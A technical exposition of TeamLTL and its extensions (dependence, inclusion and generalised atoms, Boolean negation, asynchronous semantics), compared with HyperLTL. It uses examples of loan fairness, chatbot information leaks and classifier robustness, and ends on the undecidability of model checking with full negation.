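Plain TeamLTL has no direct way to compare the values of two traces, so researchers add new atoms that can. The *dependence atom* dep(x; y) is true of a team if every two traces in the team that agree on x also agree on y. Both x and y can be lists, and their entries can be LTL formulas, evaluated on each trace in the ordinary way.

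The atom dep(h; X a) means that income alone decides approval, so it is true of the income model and false of the biased model. The atom dep(g, h; X a) is true of both. Writing X dep(h; a) instead would be a mistake, because h no longer appears on any trace at step 1. All traces would then agree on h, and the atom would require everyone to get the same answer. The atom dep(; p) means that p has the same value on all traces. All these atoms are 2-coherent.

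Splitjunctions of dependence atoms need care. The formula dep(h; X a) ∨ dep(h; X a) is true of every lending model, since we can put the approvals in one part and the refusals in the other. Virtema and colleagues' example is more useful:

G dep(i₁, i₂; o) ∨ G dep(i₂, i₃; o)

The formula is true when the runs can be divided into two parts, one in which inputs i₁ and i₂ determine the output at every step and one in which i₂ and i₃ do. Because G is inside the splitjunction, the same division has to work at every step, so dividing the runs by their output at one step no longer makes the formula trivially true.

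The *inclusion atom* x ⊆ y is true of a team if every combination of values that x takes is also a combination that y takes on some trace. Consider

(X a, g) ⊆ (X a, ¬g)

For each trace there must be another with the same answer and the opposite group, so nobody can infer an applicant's group from the answer. The income model passes, but the biased model fails because it approves only outsiders. This atom is not downward closed. It becomes false if we remove {g,h}{a}{a}… from the income model, because the only approval left belongs to an outsider.

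A *generalised atom* [φ₁, …, φₙ]_B covers both kinds. It is true if the collection of truth-value combinations that φ₁, …, φₙ take in the team belongs to B, a list of permitted collections. For h and X a there are four possible combinations and so 16 collections. Nine of these give each income at most one answer, and if B consists of those nine, the atom is equivalent to dep(h; X a). Like any condition on a bare set of traces, such an atom cannot compare approval rates. Krebs and colleagues point out that one could add quantitative atoms if teams were *multisets*, which can contain several copies of a trace.

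### Boolean disjunction and Boolean negation

The *Boolean disjunction* φ ⩖ ψ is true of a team if φ is true of the whole team or ψ is. While h ∨ ¬h is true of every team, h ⩖ ¬h is true only if all applicants have a high income or none does. The two kinds of "or" together can replace the dependence atom. The formula

(h ∧ (X a ⩖ X ¬a)) ∨ (¬h ∧ (X a ⩖ X ¬a))

splits the team by income and requires a uniform answer within each part, which is dep(h; X a). With n inputs in place of h, this method needs 2ⁿ parts. Like dependence atoms, ⩖ preserves downward closure and the empty team property.

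*Boolean negation* ~φ is true of a team exactly when φ is not. This differs from the ¬ that TeamLTL already has, because ¬h means that no trace has h, whereas ~h means that not every trace has it. The two agree on a team with one trace and can disagree on other teams:

| Team | h | ¬h | ~h | ~¬h |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only high earners | true | false | false | true |
| Only low earners | false | true | true | false |
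| Both | false | false | true | true |
| Empty | true | true | false | false |

The last column shows what ~ adds. The formula ~¬h means that at least one trace has h, so we can now express "somebody gets a loan" as ~X ¬a. The formula ~⊥ means that the team is not empty. Adding ~ makes the logic lose both downward closure and the empty team property. Boolean disjunction no longer has to be a separate operator, since φ ⩖ ψ is equivalent to ~(~φ ∧ ~ψ).

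With the splitjunction, ~ can express that a formula φ is true of some non-empty subteam. Krebs and colleagues do this with ⊤ ∨ (~⊥ ∧ φ), where ⊤ stands for "true" and the left side accepts whatever runs are left over. However, no algorithm can decide model checking for TeamLTL with unrestricted ~.

Virtema and colleagues also study two *subteam quantifiers*. The first, A φ, is true of a team if φ is true of all its subteams, and can be written with ~ as ~(⊤ ∨ ~φ). The second, written here as A¹ φ, requires φ only of each one-trace subteam, so it turns any LTL formula back into a trace property. In the two-trace example, F p is false but A¹ F p is true. Virtema and colleagues show that adding only ⩖ and A¹ to TeamLTL lets it express every downward-closed generalised atom. Adding ~⊥ as well gives all generalised atoms, including inclusion.

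### Runs that advance at different speeds

Suppose a chatbot answers the same question twice, giving the verdict at token 2 in one answer and, after a polite opening, at token 5 in the other. Let v be true only at the step with the verdict. Under synchronous semantics, F v is false because the verdicts come at different steps, even though both answers contain the verdict. Any step-by-step comparison of the texts will also mostly pair unrelated words.

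*Asynchronous* TeamLTL lets each trace advance independently. F φ is true if we can choose a step k for each trace separately so that φ is true of the team of suffixes starting at those steps. G φ is true if φ is true for all such choices. In the earlier examples, F v becomes true, and F p expresses termination rather than bounded termination. *Set semantics for asynchronous TeamLTL* (Kontinen, Sandström and Virtema, 2025) gives corrected clauses because the 2017 definition of "release" contained a small error.

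Without extra atoms or connectives, asynchronous TeamLTL is flat and so no more expressive than ordinary LTL. Additions such as dependence atoms make it more expressive. Suppose the bank's service handles one applicant per step, and in every run it lends to everybody until step 100 and only to high earners afterwards. The synchronous G dep(h; a) is true because income determines the answer at any one step. The asynchronous version, with the set-based semantics that Kontinen and colleagues introduced, requires the same rule at all steps. It is false because it also compares step 50 with step 150, and low earners get a loan at the first but not at the second.

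The set-based semantics differs from the earlier multiset semantics. Kontinen and colleagues compare the two on the formula G (p ⩖ q) and the trace {p}{q}{q}…. The formula is true for a multiset with one copy of the trace, since at each step the only trace has p or q. It is false with two copies, because one copy can stay at step 0 while the other moves to step 1. The set-based semantics treats every trace as if it had unlimited copies, so the formula is false there too.

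This version also has a simple normal form. Kontinen and colleagues prove that every asynchronous formula with ⩖ is equivalent to α₁ ⩖ … ⩖ αₙ, where each αᵢ is an ordinary LTL formula. For dep(h; X a), the αᵢ can be the four lending rules based on income alone. With twenty income bands, this list of rules is impractical to write out, but the atom stays short. *A Remark on the Expressivity of Asynchronous TeamLTL and HyperLTL* (Kontinen, Sandström and Virtema, 2024) uses the normal form to relate the logic to HyperLTL with one universal quantifier.

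Asynchronous formulas have another advantage when answers differ in length. *Stuttering* means repeating a step without any change. According to *On the Expressive Power of TeamLTL and First-Order Team Logic over Hyperproperties* (2021), stuttering does not affect asynchronous formulas without X, even if they contain ~. Two runs that go through the same changes at different speeds therefore count as the same. Synchronous TeamLTL sometimes has an easier solution. The entries of a dependence atom are evaluated on each trace separately, so dep(x; F v) means that x determines whether the verdict ever appears, regardless of when.

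Many real systems lie between lockstep and complete independence. Threads on a computer, for instance, run at different speeds but follow a schedule. *Temporal Team Semantics Revisited* (Gutsfeld, Ohrem and colleagues, 2021) models this with *time evaluation functions*. The function τ(i, t) gives the position trace t has reached when a global clock shows i. At each tick, at least one trace must advance, and no trace may go back or skip a step. One can also require fairness, so that no trace waits forever.

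A formula can then hold for *some* time evaluation function or for *all* of them. In the chatbot example, F v holds for some, because the first answer can wait at token 2 until the second reaches token 5. The lockstep schedule is also permitted, and F v fails under it, so F v does not hold for all.

The "some" version loses downward closure, while the "all" version remains downward closed. Gutsfeld and colleagues give a counterexample for the "some" version, using the formula X X p and two copies of the trace {p}{p}∅∅…. One copy can advance at the first tick and the other at the second, so after two ticks both are at step 1, where p is true. If we remove a copy, the remaining one must advance at both ticks and reaches step 2, where p is false.

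Synchronous TeamLTL is a special case of the "some" version. Add an atom c that is true at every even step of every trace and false at every odd one. The formula

c ∧ G ((c ∧ X ¬c) ∨ (¬c ∧ X c))

is then true only if all traces advance at every tick, because on a trace that waited, c would keep its value for two ticks. Adding this formula to a specification with ∧ forces lockstep.

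## Writing the requirements in TeamLTL, and what HyperLTL says differently

Each requirement needs a formula and a small team to test it on. The translations and tests below follow from the definitions, except where a source is cited.

### Equal treatment

"Income alone decides approval" is dep(h; X a). In general, dependency fairness puts every feature except the protected one on the left of the atom and the label on the right. A classifier with ten labels needs four atoms to encode the label, so the formula becomes

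dep(n₁, …, nₘ; X c₁, X c₂, X c₃, X c₄)

Two runs that differ only in the protected attribute agree on everything to the left of the semicolon, so they must get the same label.

A model that samples its answers fails this test, because the same applicant can get both answers. If the trace records the random seed in atoms r, dep(h, r; X a) compares only runs with the same seed.

### Non-interference, at each step and over a whole history

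The obvious formula for non-interference is G dep(l; o), where l is Ben's low input and o is his low output. It requires that, at every step, runs with the same l have the same o. The leaking chatbot, with runs {l,s}{o}{o}… and {l}∅∅…, violates it because at step 1 neither run has l but only one has o.

Unfortunately, it is also false of a chatbot that knows no secrets. Suppose Ben asks a question in one run and gets an answer at the next step, while in the other run he asks nothing:

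{l}{o}∅∅… and ∅∅∅∅…

At step 1 the two runs agree on l and differ on o, so the formula fails, even though Ben's own question is the only cause of the difference. G dep(l; X o) allows for a one-step delay and accepts this pair, but it would reject a chatbot that remembers what Ben wrote two steps earlier. The usual condition, ∀π. ∀π′. G (l_π ↔ l_π′) → G (o_π ↔ o_π′), compares outputs only if Ben's inputs agree throughout. G dep(l; o) is strictly stronger than this condition.

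A single dependence atom cannot compare entire input histories when inputs keep arriving. With n LTL formulas on its left side, it can distinguish at most 2ⁿ histories. For a session with a last step N, we can list the inputs so far in a separate atom for each output:

dep(l; o) ∧ dep(l, X l; X o) ∧ … ∧ dep(l, X l, …, Xᴺ l; Xᴺ o)

This matches the "weak until" version of non-interference up to step N. With N = 100, the atoms have 5,151 input entries in total. If all the input arrives at the start, a much shorter formula is enough. *On the Complexity of Linear Temporal Logic with Team Semantics* (Lück, 2020) uses dep(in₁, …, inₙ; G (end → out)) for each output, where "end" marks the end of the computation. This formula compares final answers even if the runs take different lengths of time, so it ignores timing leaks. It also treats a run that never ends as if "out" were true, because G (end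 → out) then holds trivially.

For unlimited histories, we need to talk about subteams. Every subteam that always agrees on the inputs must always agree on the outputs:

A (~G dep(; l) ⩖ G dep(; o))

If the usual condition holds and the traces of a subteam agree on l at every step, then they also agree on o at every step, so G dep(; o) is true of the subteam. Conversely, if the team formula holds, applying it to each two-trace subteam gives the usual condition. The team formula is true of the chatbot without secrets, because its two runs disagree on l at step 0, and false of the leaking chatbot.

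Writing out the subteam quantifier A gives

~(⊤ ∨ (G dep(; l) ∧ ~G dep(; o)))

Lück defines the dependence atom dep(l; o) in the same way, as ~(⊤ ∨ (dep(; l) ∧ ~dep(; o))), so the two forms of non-interference differ only in the position of G. If G is in front of the whole definition, we choose a step first and then a subteam, whereas if G is inside, we choose the subteam first and then follow it through time.

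Some team logics have an *intuitionistic implication*, which is true of a team if every subteam that satisfies the left side also satisfies the right side. With it, the requirement is "G dep(; l) implies G dep(; o)". The material implication that Lück defines, ~φ ⩖ ψ, does not work because it is evaluated only on the whole team. If we add the run ∅∅∅…, in which Ben asks nothing, to the leaking chatbot, the runs no longer all agree on l, so the material implication is true even though the chatbot still leaks.

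### Hiding a secret

A chatbot that samples its answers can meet a weaker requirement, namely that an observer cannot infer the secret from the outputs. Virtema and colleagues express a form of this with the inclusion atom (o₁, …, oₙ, s) ⊆ (o₁, …, oₙ, ¬s). For every run there must be another with the same outputs and the opposite secret. In the coin-flipping chatbot the answer comes one step after the secret, so the atom becomes

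(l, X o, s) ⊆ (l, X o, ¬s)

This is true of the four runs {l,s}{o}…, {l,s}∅…, {l}{o}… and {l}∅…. Removing {l,s}∅… makes it false, because {l}∅… then has no counterpart with the secret. The atom therefore protects both values of the secret, unlike Beutner and Finkbeiner's variant of non-inference.

For longer conversations, Gutsfeld and colleagues put a "for all schedules" version of G in front of such an atom. Even in lockstep, however, G lets every step have a different counterpart, which can hide a leak. Suppose Ben gets two yes-or-no answers, which are equal if Ana is ill and different if she is well:

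| Ana | Run |
|---|---|
| Ill | {s}{s,o}{s,o}{s}{s}… |
| Ill | {s}{s}{s}{s}{s}… |
| Well | ∅{o}∅∅∅… |
| Well | ∅∅{o}∅∅… |

At each step taken alone, every output that occurs is possible with either secret, so G ((o, s) ⊆ (o, ¬s)) is true. But Ben only has to compare the two answers to know whether Ana is ill. The atom (X o, X X o, s) ⊆ (X o, X X o, ¬s) detects the leak, since no run without s has two positive answers. Like the dependence atom, it covers only a fixed number of steps. HyperLTL can demand one counterpart for the entire run:

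∀π. ∃π′. G ((o_π ↔ o_π′) ∧ (s_π ↔ ¬s_π′))

Bartocci, Ferrère and colleagues (2021), in *Flavours of Sequential Information Flow*, study the same distinction for *independence*. Here x and y are independent if, for any two runs, a third has the x of the first and the y of the second. In their "point semantics" the third run may change from step to step, and in their "segment semantics" it must be the same throughout. The team formula for the point version is G [x, y]_B. The list B contains the collections of value pairs in which every x-value that occurs is combined with every y-value that occurs, which is true of 10 of the 16 possible collections. (Independence is slightly weaker than the inclusion atom because it also permits a secret that never varies.)

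HyperLTL has difficulty with the point version. Bartocci and colleagues' smallest example compares two teams, where 10 means that x is true and y is false:

| First team | Second team |
|---|---|
| 11 11 11 00 00… | 11 11 11 00 00… |
| 10 00 00 00 00… | 10 00 00 00 00… |
| 01 00 00 00 00… | 01 00 00 00 00… |
| 00 10 10 00 00… | 00 10 00 00 00… |
| 00 01 01 00 00… | 00 01 00 00 00… |

In the first team, all four pairs occur at steps 0, 1 and 2, and only 00 occurs after that, so x and y are independent at every step. In the second team, only 11 and 00 occur at step 2, so x determines y there. Each trace in the first team contains the same pairs as the corresponding trace in the second, but a different number of times. A HyperLTL sentence with one trace quantifier and a single G in front of a condition without temporal operators therefore cannot distinguish the teams. For any larger number of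 quantifiers, there are larger teams of this kind that sentences of this form cannot distinguish. Bartocci and colleagues conjecture that no HyperLTL sentence of any form can express the point version.

They also consider a requirement that changes during the run: y must be independent of x until an event a, and z must be independent of x from then on. If a comes at the same step in every run, the point version is easy to write in TeamLTL:

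(¬a ∧ [x, y]_B) U (a ∧ G [x, z]_B)

HyperLTL can express the segment version of this, but it can't express either version if *a* occurs at different steps in different runs. Synchronous TeamLTL has no obvious formula for that case either, because its "until" operator moves all traces forward together.

### The same possible outcomes for both groups

Replacing the secret with group membership gives a weak form of group fairness, the earlier requirement that both groups have the same possible answers at each income:

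(h, X a, g) ⊆ (h, X a, ¬g)

The income model satisfies this atom. The biased model does not, because it refuses a high earner in the group but none outside it.

The condition is weak because one example of each outcome is enough. A bank can pass while approving 99% of high earners outside the group and 1% of those inside it, provided that it also approves some low earners and refuses others both inside and outside the group, or treats all low earners alike. But a bank fails, however it treats its applicants, if it has any high earners outside the group but only low earners inside it.

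A splitjunction can restrict the condition to some of the applicants. If r again means that the applicant would repay, a version of equal opportunity for possible outcomes is

¬r ∨ (r ∧ ((X a, g) ⊆ (X a, ¬g)))

The atoms r and ¬r force everyone who would repay into the right part and everyone else into the left, which has no further condition. Lück defines a general connective of this kind, which applies a formula only to the traces that meet a given condition.

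### Robustness with two grids

A dependence atom compares runs that agree exactly, but robustness concerns inputs that are merely close. Virtema and colleagues mention robustness as an example of a hyperproperty, though none of their atoms measures distance. One workaround is to divide the input range into cells and require all inputs in a cell to get the same label.

A single grid is not enough, because it can put two values that are within the tolerance into different cells. Suppose the tolerance ε is €100, the cells are €200 wide, and one cell boundary is at €30,000, which is also the bank's cutoff. Each cell then has only one label, although €29,950 and €30,010 are within the tolerance and have different labels. A second grid, shifted by €100, has a cell from €29,900 to €30,100 that contains both.

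In general, let both grids have cells of width 2ε, each including its lower end but not its upper end. The first grid has its boundaries at the even multiples of ε and the second at the odd multiples. Let u and v stand for the atoms that encode an input's cell in the two grids. The condition is

dep(u; X a) ∧ dep(v; X a)

*It implies robustness at distance ε.* Take two inputs x < y with y − x ≤ ε. A grid puts them in different cells exactly when it has a boundary b with x < b ≤ y. The interval (x, y] is at most ε long, so it contains at most one multiple of ε. Each multiple of ε is a boundary of only one grid, so x and y share a cell in at least one grid and have the same label.

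A classifier that is robust at distance 2ε gives the same label to any two inputs in the same cell, because they are less than 2ε apart.

The grids can wrongly report a robust model as non-robust when two inputs with different labels are between ε and 2ε apart. If nobody earns between €29,920 and €30,070, the bank's model is robust at €100, but incomes of €29,910 and €30,080 share a cell in the second grid and have different labels. Using more grids narrows this range. With m grids, each shifted by a further 1/m of a cell, cells of width εm/(m − 1) are enough, so eleven grids reduce the upper distance from 2ε to 1.1ε.

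For incomes up to €100,000, nine atoms can encode the cell in each of the two original grids. But plain robustness still permits only constant classifiers on a connected range of inputs, so a useful specification also needs a confidence threshold. If c is true when the confidence is above κ, the symmetric version from Athavale and colleagues' work becomes

X ¬c ∨ (X c ∧ dep(u; X a) ∧ dep(v; X a))

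The split puts all the unconfident runs in the left part, so only the confident ones have to agree. The same two proofs apply, because they depend only on which pairs of inputs share a cell.

With d features, suppose two inputs are close if every feature differs by at most ε. For each feature, one of the two grids keeps the inputs in the same cell, but it may be a different grid for each feature, so checking all combinations takes 2ᵈ grids. Alternatively, d + 1 grids are enough if the cells are (d + 1)ε wide and each grid is shifted by a further ε along every feature. Each feature can then separate two close inputs in at most one grid, so the inputs share a cell in at least one. However, this requires a wider margin, since the condition now follows only from robustness at (d + 1)ε.

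For a network with four inputs, the choice is between 16 grids with cells of side 2ε and 5 grids with cells of side 5ε. For the activity network with 561 inputs, the first method needs 2⁵⁶¹ grids, a number with 169 digits. The second needs only 562, but at ε = 0.001 their cells cover more than half the range of every feature, so a classifier that gives each cell one label can hardly classify anything. Using straight-line distance makes the problem worse, because two points in a cube of side 2ε can be almost 2ε√d apart.

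HyperLTL needs no grids if the inputs are whole numbers in binary. "These two incomes differ by at most 100" is then a Boolean condition on the bits of π and π′, so it can go directly to the left of the arrow. TeamLTL can do the same with a custom atom. Krebs and colleagues allow any atom that a first-order formula over the traces can define, including "for all t and t′, if t and t′ are close, they have the same label". This is exact, but the two trace quantifiers are still there, in the definition of the atom instead of the formula.

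### Why these atoms cannot express parity

Demographic parity compares rates, so suppose each applicant has an identity and hence a separate trace. Even then, no downward closed logic can express parity, because a fair team can have an unfair subteam, as shown earlier, and a downward closed formula true of the fair team is also true of that subteam. This rules out TeamLTL with any combination of dependence atoms, ⩖ and the two subteam quantifiers.

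Inclusion atoms are not downward closed, but neither they nor any other generalised atom [φ₁, …, φₙ]_B can express parity, even with a tolerance of 0.05. An atom's truth value depends on which combinations of truth values the n formulas take in the team, not on how many traces have each combination. There are at most 2ⁿ combinations, so among 2ⁿ + 1 approved group members, two must have the same one, whatever the formulas record about their identities. Call their traces t and t′. Consider a team with t, one refused group member, one approved outsider and one refused outsider. Both approval rates are one half. Adding t′ raises the group's rate to two thirds, which breaks parity, but the atom keeps the same truth value because no new combination appears.

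For a fixed list of applicants, an atom can refer to each applicant individually, and B can contain every fair result. This is impractical, because with 100 applicants in each group and one answer per applicant, there are about 9 × 10⁵⁸ ways to approve equal numbers from both groups.

The argument about atoms does not cover every formula that combines them with temporal operators and ~. In an undecidability proof, Virtema and colleagues represent a counter's value by the number of different suffixes in a team. The count is unreliable because two traces with the same remaining steps merge into one, though a single use of the quantifier A can prevent this. So it remains open here whether some complicated formula with ~ expresses parity when applicants have identities. Without identities, no formula can express it, because a fair and an unfair bank can have the same set of traces.

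### Teams with counts or probabilities

Some versions of team semantics for first-order logic keep the missing information by using multisets or probabilities. In *probabilistic* team semantics, which Durand and colleagues presented in 2018, a team gives every assignment a probability. An *independence atom* x ⊥ y is true of such a team if the values of x and y are statistically independent.

Applied to group membership and approval, this is demographic parity. The atom g ⊥ X a would mean

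P(g ∧ X a) = P(g) · P(X a)

With 100 applicants in each group and approval rates of 0.30 and 0.60, the left side is 0.15 and the right side is 0.5 · 0.45 = 0.225, so the atom is false. If the bank approves 60 from each group, both sides are 0.30. A conditional atom, "g and X a are independent given r", would express equalised odds. The conditional atom "s and X o are independent given l" would mean that Ben's answer reveals nothing about Ana's illness beyond what his own question does.

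This would be a convenient language for group fairness, but no temporal version seems to exist yet. Krebs and colleagues' 2024 overview of later work on TeamLTL lists none. A temporal version would need a Markov chain in place of a Kripke structure, to give the traces their probabilities. When X removes a step and two traces become identical, their probabilities would add up. In the first-order version, a splitjunction divides the team's probability between two parts. This makes (g ⊥ X a) ∨ (g ⊥ X a) true of every bank, because we can put all approvals in one part and all refusals in the other, just as with dependence atoms.

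The new logic would add little for parity alone, because HyperPCTL and even ordinary probabilistic model checkers can already compute the three probabilities. It would be more useful for a requirement such as "the applicants can be divided into two parts, with parity in each", provided that further conditions rule out the trivial division.

Gutsfeld and colleagues already use multisets in temporal team logic. Their splits never place the same copy of a trace in both parts, so the number of copies stays correct. An atom for parity could compare products of counts, such as 30 · 100 with 60 · 100, but the usual atoms they study, like dependence and inclusion, ignore the number of copies. A multiset from a Kripke structure also has one copy of a trace for each path that produces it, so the counts depend on how the graph is drawn. The six-state biased model has one path for each kind of applicant,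 however many apply. To get the right counts, the graph would need a separate path for every applicant.

### What each logic cannot express

Krebs and colleagues prove that synchronous TeamLTL and HyperLTL are incomparable: each can express something the other cannot.

*No TeamLTL formula is equivalent to the HyperLTL sentence ∃π. p_π.* The HyperLTL sentence is true of the team with the traces {p}∅∅… and ∅∅∅…. An equivalent TeamLTL formula would also be true of this team and, by downward closure, of ∅∅∅… alone, where ∃π. p_π is false. Adding Boolean negation to TeamLTL helps, but adding dependence atoms doesn't, because they preserve downward closure.

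*No HyperLTL sentence is equivalent to F p.* For this half, Krebs and colleagues rely on a 2015 theorem by Bozzelli, Maubert and Pinchinat. Two special cases are easy to prove directly. The first is a sentence with k universal quantifiers and no existential ones. Consider a team of N > k traces, where each trace has p at every step from 0 to N − 1 except one, the missing step is different for each trace, and p never holds after step N − 1. Any k of these traces have p together at some step, so a sentence equivalent to F p would be true of every subteam of at most k traces. It would then be true of the whole team too, because its quantifiers pick out at most k traces at once. But F p is false of the whole team, since there is no step at which all N traces have p. The second case is a sentence with only existential quantifiers. Such a sentence stays true when we add traces, whereas adding ∅∅∅…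 to a team makes F p false. The 2015 theorem also covers sentences that mix the two kinds of quantifier.

The cause is the order of the quantifiers. F p means "there is a step such that, for all traces, p holds at that step". In a HyperLTL sentence, the trace quantifiers come before the temporal operators, so ∀π. F p_π allows a different step for each trace. The point version of independence is a problem for the same reason.

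*HyperQPTL* removes this restriction by adding quantifiers over new atomic statements. Such a quantifier can mark steps before the traces are chosen:

∃q. ∀π. F q ∧ G (q → p_π)

The mark q is the same on all traces, so the formula is equivalent to the team formula F p. HyperQPTL⁺ also has quantifiers that can mark each trace differently and so can pick out a subteam. Virtema and colleagues use these quantifiers to translate every formula of TeamLTL with ⩖, ~⊥ and A¹, with only a linear increase in length. One universal trace quantifier is enough for formulas without ~⊥, which are downward closed. Formulas with ~⊥ also need existential trace quantifiers before the universal one.

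*The Complexity of Fragments of Second-Order HyperLTL* (2025) studies a related extension that quantifies directly over sets of traces. In the extension's "closed-world" version, these sets contain only the system's own traces, much like the subteams in A φ.

HyperLTL can express every requirement that concerns at most k traces at a time. Virtema and colleagues prove that each k-coherent formula of TeamLTL, even with ~, has an equivalent HyperLTL sentence with k universal quantifiers. Their translation replaces the team with k trace variables and each splitjunction with a list of all ways to divide those variables between its two parts. For example, dep(h; X a) without the atom is

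(h ∧ (X a ⩖ X ¬a)) ∨ (¬h ∧ (X a ⩖ X ¬a))

There are nine ways to divide two variables, since each can go left, right or into both parts. Five of these put at least one variable in both parts, which is impossible because a trace cannot have both h and ¬h. If π and π′ go into different parts, their incomes differ and there is nothing more to check. If they go into the same part, their incomes are equal, so their answers must be too. These cases give (h_π ↔ h_π′) → X (a_π ↔ a_π′), the sentence from the lending example. For k variables there are 3ᵏ cases per splitjunction, so the translated formula can be much longer.

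Asynchronous TeamLTL is much closer to HyperLTL. Krebs and colleagues showed in 2017 that, without extra connectives, it is exactly as expressive as HyperLTL with one universal quantifier. Kontinen and colleagues prove that adding ⩖ gives exactly the combinations of such one-quantifier sentences using "and" and "or". Also allowing ~, except inside G or on the left of U, adds the negations of these sentences, such as "some trace has p".

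### Shorter formulas or visible quantifiers

Virtema and colleagues argue that team formulas are more concise and readable. LTL became popular partly because its operators replace explicit variables for points in time, and team semantics might do the same for traces. One of their examples is a system in which a hidden input decides whether all runs agree on a or all agree on b. In TeamLTL this is

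G (a ⩖ ¬a) ∨ G (b ⩖ ¬b)

and in HyperLTL it is

∃π₁. ∃π₂. ∀π. G (a_π₁ ↔ a_π) ∨ G (b_π₂ ↔ b_π)

The requirements in this section allow a broader comparison:

| Requirement | TeamLTL | HyperLTL |
|---|---|---|
| Income alone decides | dep(h; X a) | ∀π. ∀π′. (h_π ↔ h_π′) → X (a_π ↔ a_π′) |
| Same input at a step, same output at that step | G dep(l; o) | ∀π. ∀π′. G ((l_π ↔ l_π′) → (o_π ↔ o_π′)) |
| Same input history, same output history | A (~G dep(; l) ⩖ G dep(; o)) | ∀π. ∀π′. G (l_π ↔ l_π′) → G (o_π ↔ o_π′) |
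| Same possible outcomes for both groups | (h, X a, g) ⊆ (h, X a, ¬g) | ∀π. ∃π′. (h_π ↔ h_π′) ∧ (g_π ↔ ¬g_π′) ∧ X (a_π ↔ a_π′) |
| x and y independent at every step | G [x, y]_B | none known |
| One deadline for all runs | F p | none exists |

The team formulas are shorter, but only modestly so in the first four rows. With twenty inputs instead of one, the formulas in both columns grow at the same rate. Much of the difference in length also comes from the atoms, whose definitions contain the same quantifiers as the HyperLTL sentences. TeamLTL has a real advantage in the last two rows, where the order of choices matters.

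TeamLTL's readability is more doubtful. The second and third rows express very different security guarantees, and the HyperLTL column makes the difference visible. If Ben's inputs differ at an earlier step, the outputs at later steps still count in the second row but not in the third. A reader of G dep(l; o) has to remember that the atom applies only to the current step. TeamLTL has other traps of this kind, such as the difference between φ and φ ∨ φ, or between ¬ and ~. An engineer who knows ordinary LTL could easily misread such a formula, and a checker would then verify the wrong requirement without warning.

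*Flavors of Quantifiers in Hyperlogics* (Chalupa, Henzinger and Oliveira da Costa, 2025) instead makes even more of the quantifiers explicit. Its *hypertrace logic* has separate variables for traces and for points in time, so a formula always shows the order in which traces and times are chosen. It also distinguishes quantifiers over the system's own traces from quantifiers over all possible traces. One example is the requirement that a system produce an output for every possible input, including inputs that never occur in its traces. When all trace quantifiers come before all time quantifiers, the logic is exactly as expressive as HyperQPTL.

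Missing inputs can also hide unfairness. If we delete the trace {g,h}∅∅… from the biased model, no high earner in the group remains, and dep(h; X a) becomes true. The HyperLTL version also becomes true, since both logics evaluate formulas only over the traces they are given. In the lending example, the inclusion atom (⊤, ⊤) ⊆ (g, h) requires at least one high earner in the group, and three similar atoms require the other kinds of applicant. A service whose inputs never stop has infinitely many possible input histories, so no finite list of such atoms can cover them all.

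## Why full negation makes the logic uncheckable

No algorithm can decide, for every Kripke structure and every TeamLTL formula with Boolean negation (~), whether the structure satisfies the formula. This problem is far harder than most undecidable problems in verification. The difficulty comes from using ~ together with the splitjunction. However, giving up ~ is a loss because it is very useful for writing specifications.

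### What a specifier needs ~ for

One use of full negation is to state that a violation exists. The atom dep(h; X a) means that income alone decides approval, so ~dep(h; X a) means that two applicants with the same income get different answers. A tester could use this to confirm that a deliberately biased model is biased before trying a fairness tool on it. No downward closed formula can express this property, because it can be true of a team but is false of every one-trace subteam.

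Another use is an implication between two conditions on the team. "If φ then ψ" is ~φ ⩖ ψ. For example, a regulator might require that if nobody in the group gets a loan, nobody outside it does either:

~(¬g ∨ X ¬a) ⩖ (g ∨ X ¬a)

The biased model violates this because it refuses everyone in the group but approves high earners outside it. The income model satisfies it because a high earner in the group gets a loan.

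A checker that supports ~ also needs no special support for dependence and inclusion atoms, since ~ and the other connectives can define both. For single atomic statements, x ⊆ y is equivalent to

(¬x ⩖ ~¬y) ∧ (x ⩖ ~y)

The first half means that if some trace has x, then some trace has y. The second half means that if some trace lacks x, then some trace lacks y. This method takes 2ⁿ such conditions for lists of n atoms, but Lück points out that shorter definitions exist, with length polynomial in n.

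### Degrees of undecidability

A problem is undecidable if no algorithm always gives the right answer, but some undecidable problems are much harder than others. Frenkel, Regaud and Zimmermann (2026), in *The Complexity of Second-Order HyperLTL*, describe the usual scale. It depends on what kinds of object a formula about the natural numbers has to quantify over to define the problem. Four levels matter here:

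- *The halting problem, or Σ⁰₁.* Does a given program ever stop? The answer is yes if there is a *number* n such that the program stops after n steps. We can run the program and wait, so we eventually find out about every program that stops. No method recognises all the programs that never stop.
- *Σ¹₁.* Here the definition starts with "there is a *set* of numbers such that…", followed by any condition that quantifies only over numbers. A typical question is whether a program that can choose between instructions has an infinite run in which it returns to a certain instruction infinitely often. Waiting no longer helps, because no finite part of a run settles the question.
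- *Second-order arithmetic.* Which sentences about numbers and sets of numbers are true? The sentences can alternate between "for every set" and "there is a set" as often as they like.
- *Third-order arithmetic.* The sentences can also quantify over sets of sets of numbers. One of them is equivalent to the continuum hypothesis, a statement about the sizes of infinite sets that the standard axioms of set theory neither prove nor refute.

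Even an imaginary machine that answered every question at one level could not answer every question at the next.

For a verification tool, the biggest difference is between the first level and the others. If a problem is equivalent to the halting problem, a search with no time limit can eventually confirm either every correct system or every incorrect one, depending on the direction of the equivalence. For problems from Σ¹₁ upwards, no search can do either.

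### Lück's theorem

Lück proved in 2020 that model checking for TeamLTL with ~ is equivalent to third-order arithmetic, meaning that a simple program can translate any question of one kind into a question of the other. The same is true of satisfiability, the problem of whether any team satisfies a given formula.

A simpler argument by Krebs and colleagues shows how much of this difficulty exists without time. Each trace represents one way of making n atoms true or false, so there are 2ⁿ traces and 2^(2ⁿ) teams. With five atoms, there are already more than four billion teams. The argument gives a lower bound of alternating exponential time, which is very high but doesn't rule out an algorithm. Lück's proof rules one out by using the infinite length of traces.

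With ~ and the splitjunction, a formula can require φ to hold in some non-empty subteam, written ⊤ ∨ (~⊥ ∧ φ), or in every subteam, written ~(⊤ ∨ ~φ). By nesting these two constructions, a formula can alternate between "for every set of traces" and "there is a set of traces". Lück also defines versions that shrink only one marked part of the team, to a single trace if necessary.

**Encoding numbers.** A trace encodes the number n if it has a blank step, then n zeros, then a one, and only zeros after that. The atom "end" marks the steps after the one. The numbers 2 and 4 are

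∅{0}{0}{1}{0,end}{0,end}{0,end}…

∅{0}{0}{0}{0}{1}{0,end}…

To check that the first number is smaller, we look for a step at which the first trace has "end" and the second has 1. Step 5 is such a step, but if we swap the numbers, there is none. This comparison depends on synchronous time because F has to move both traces forward together.

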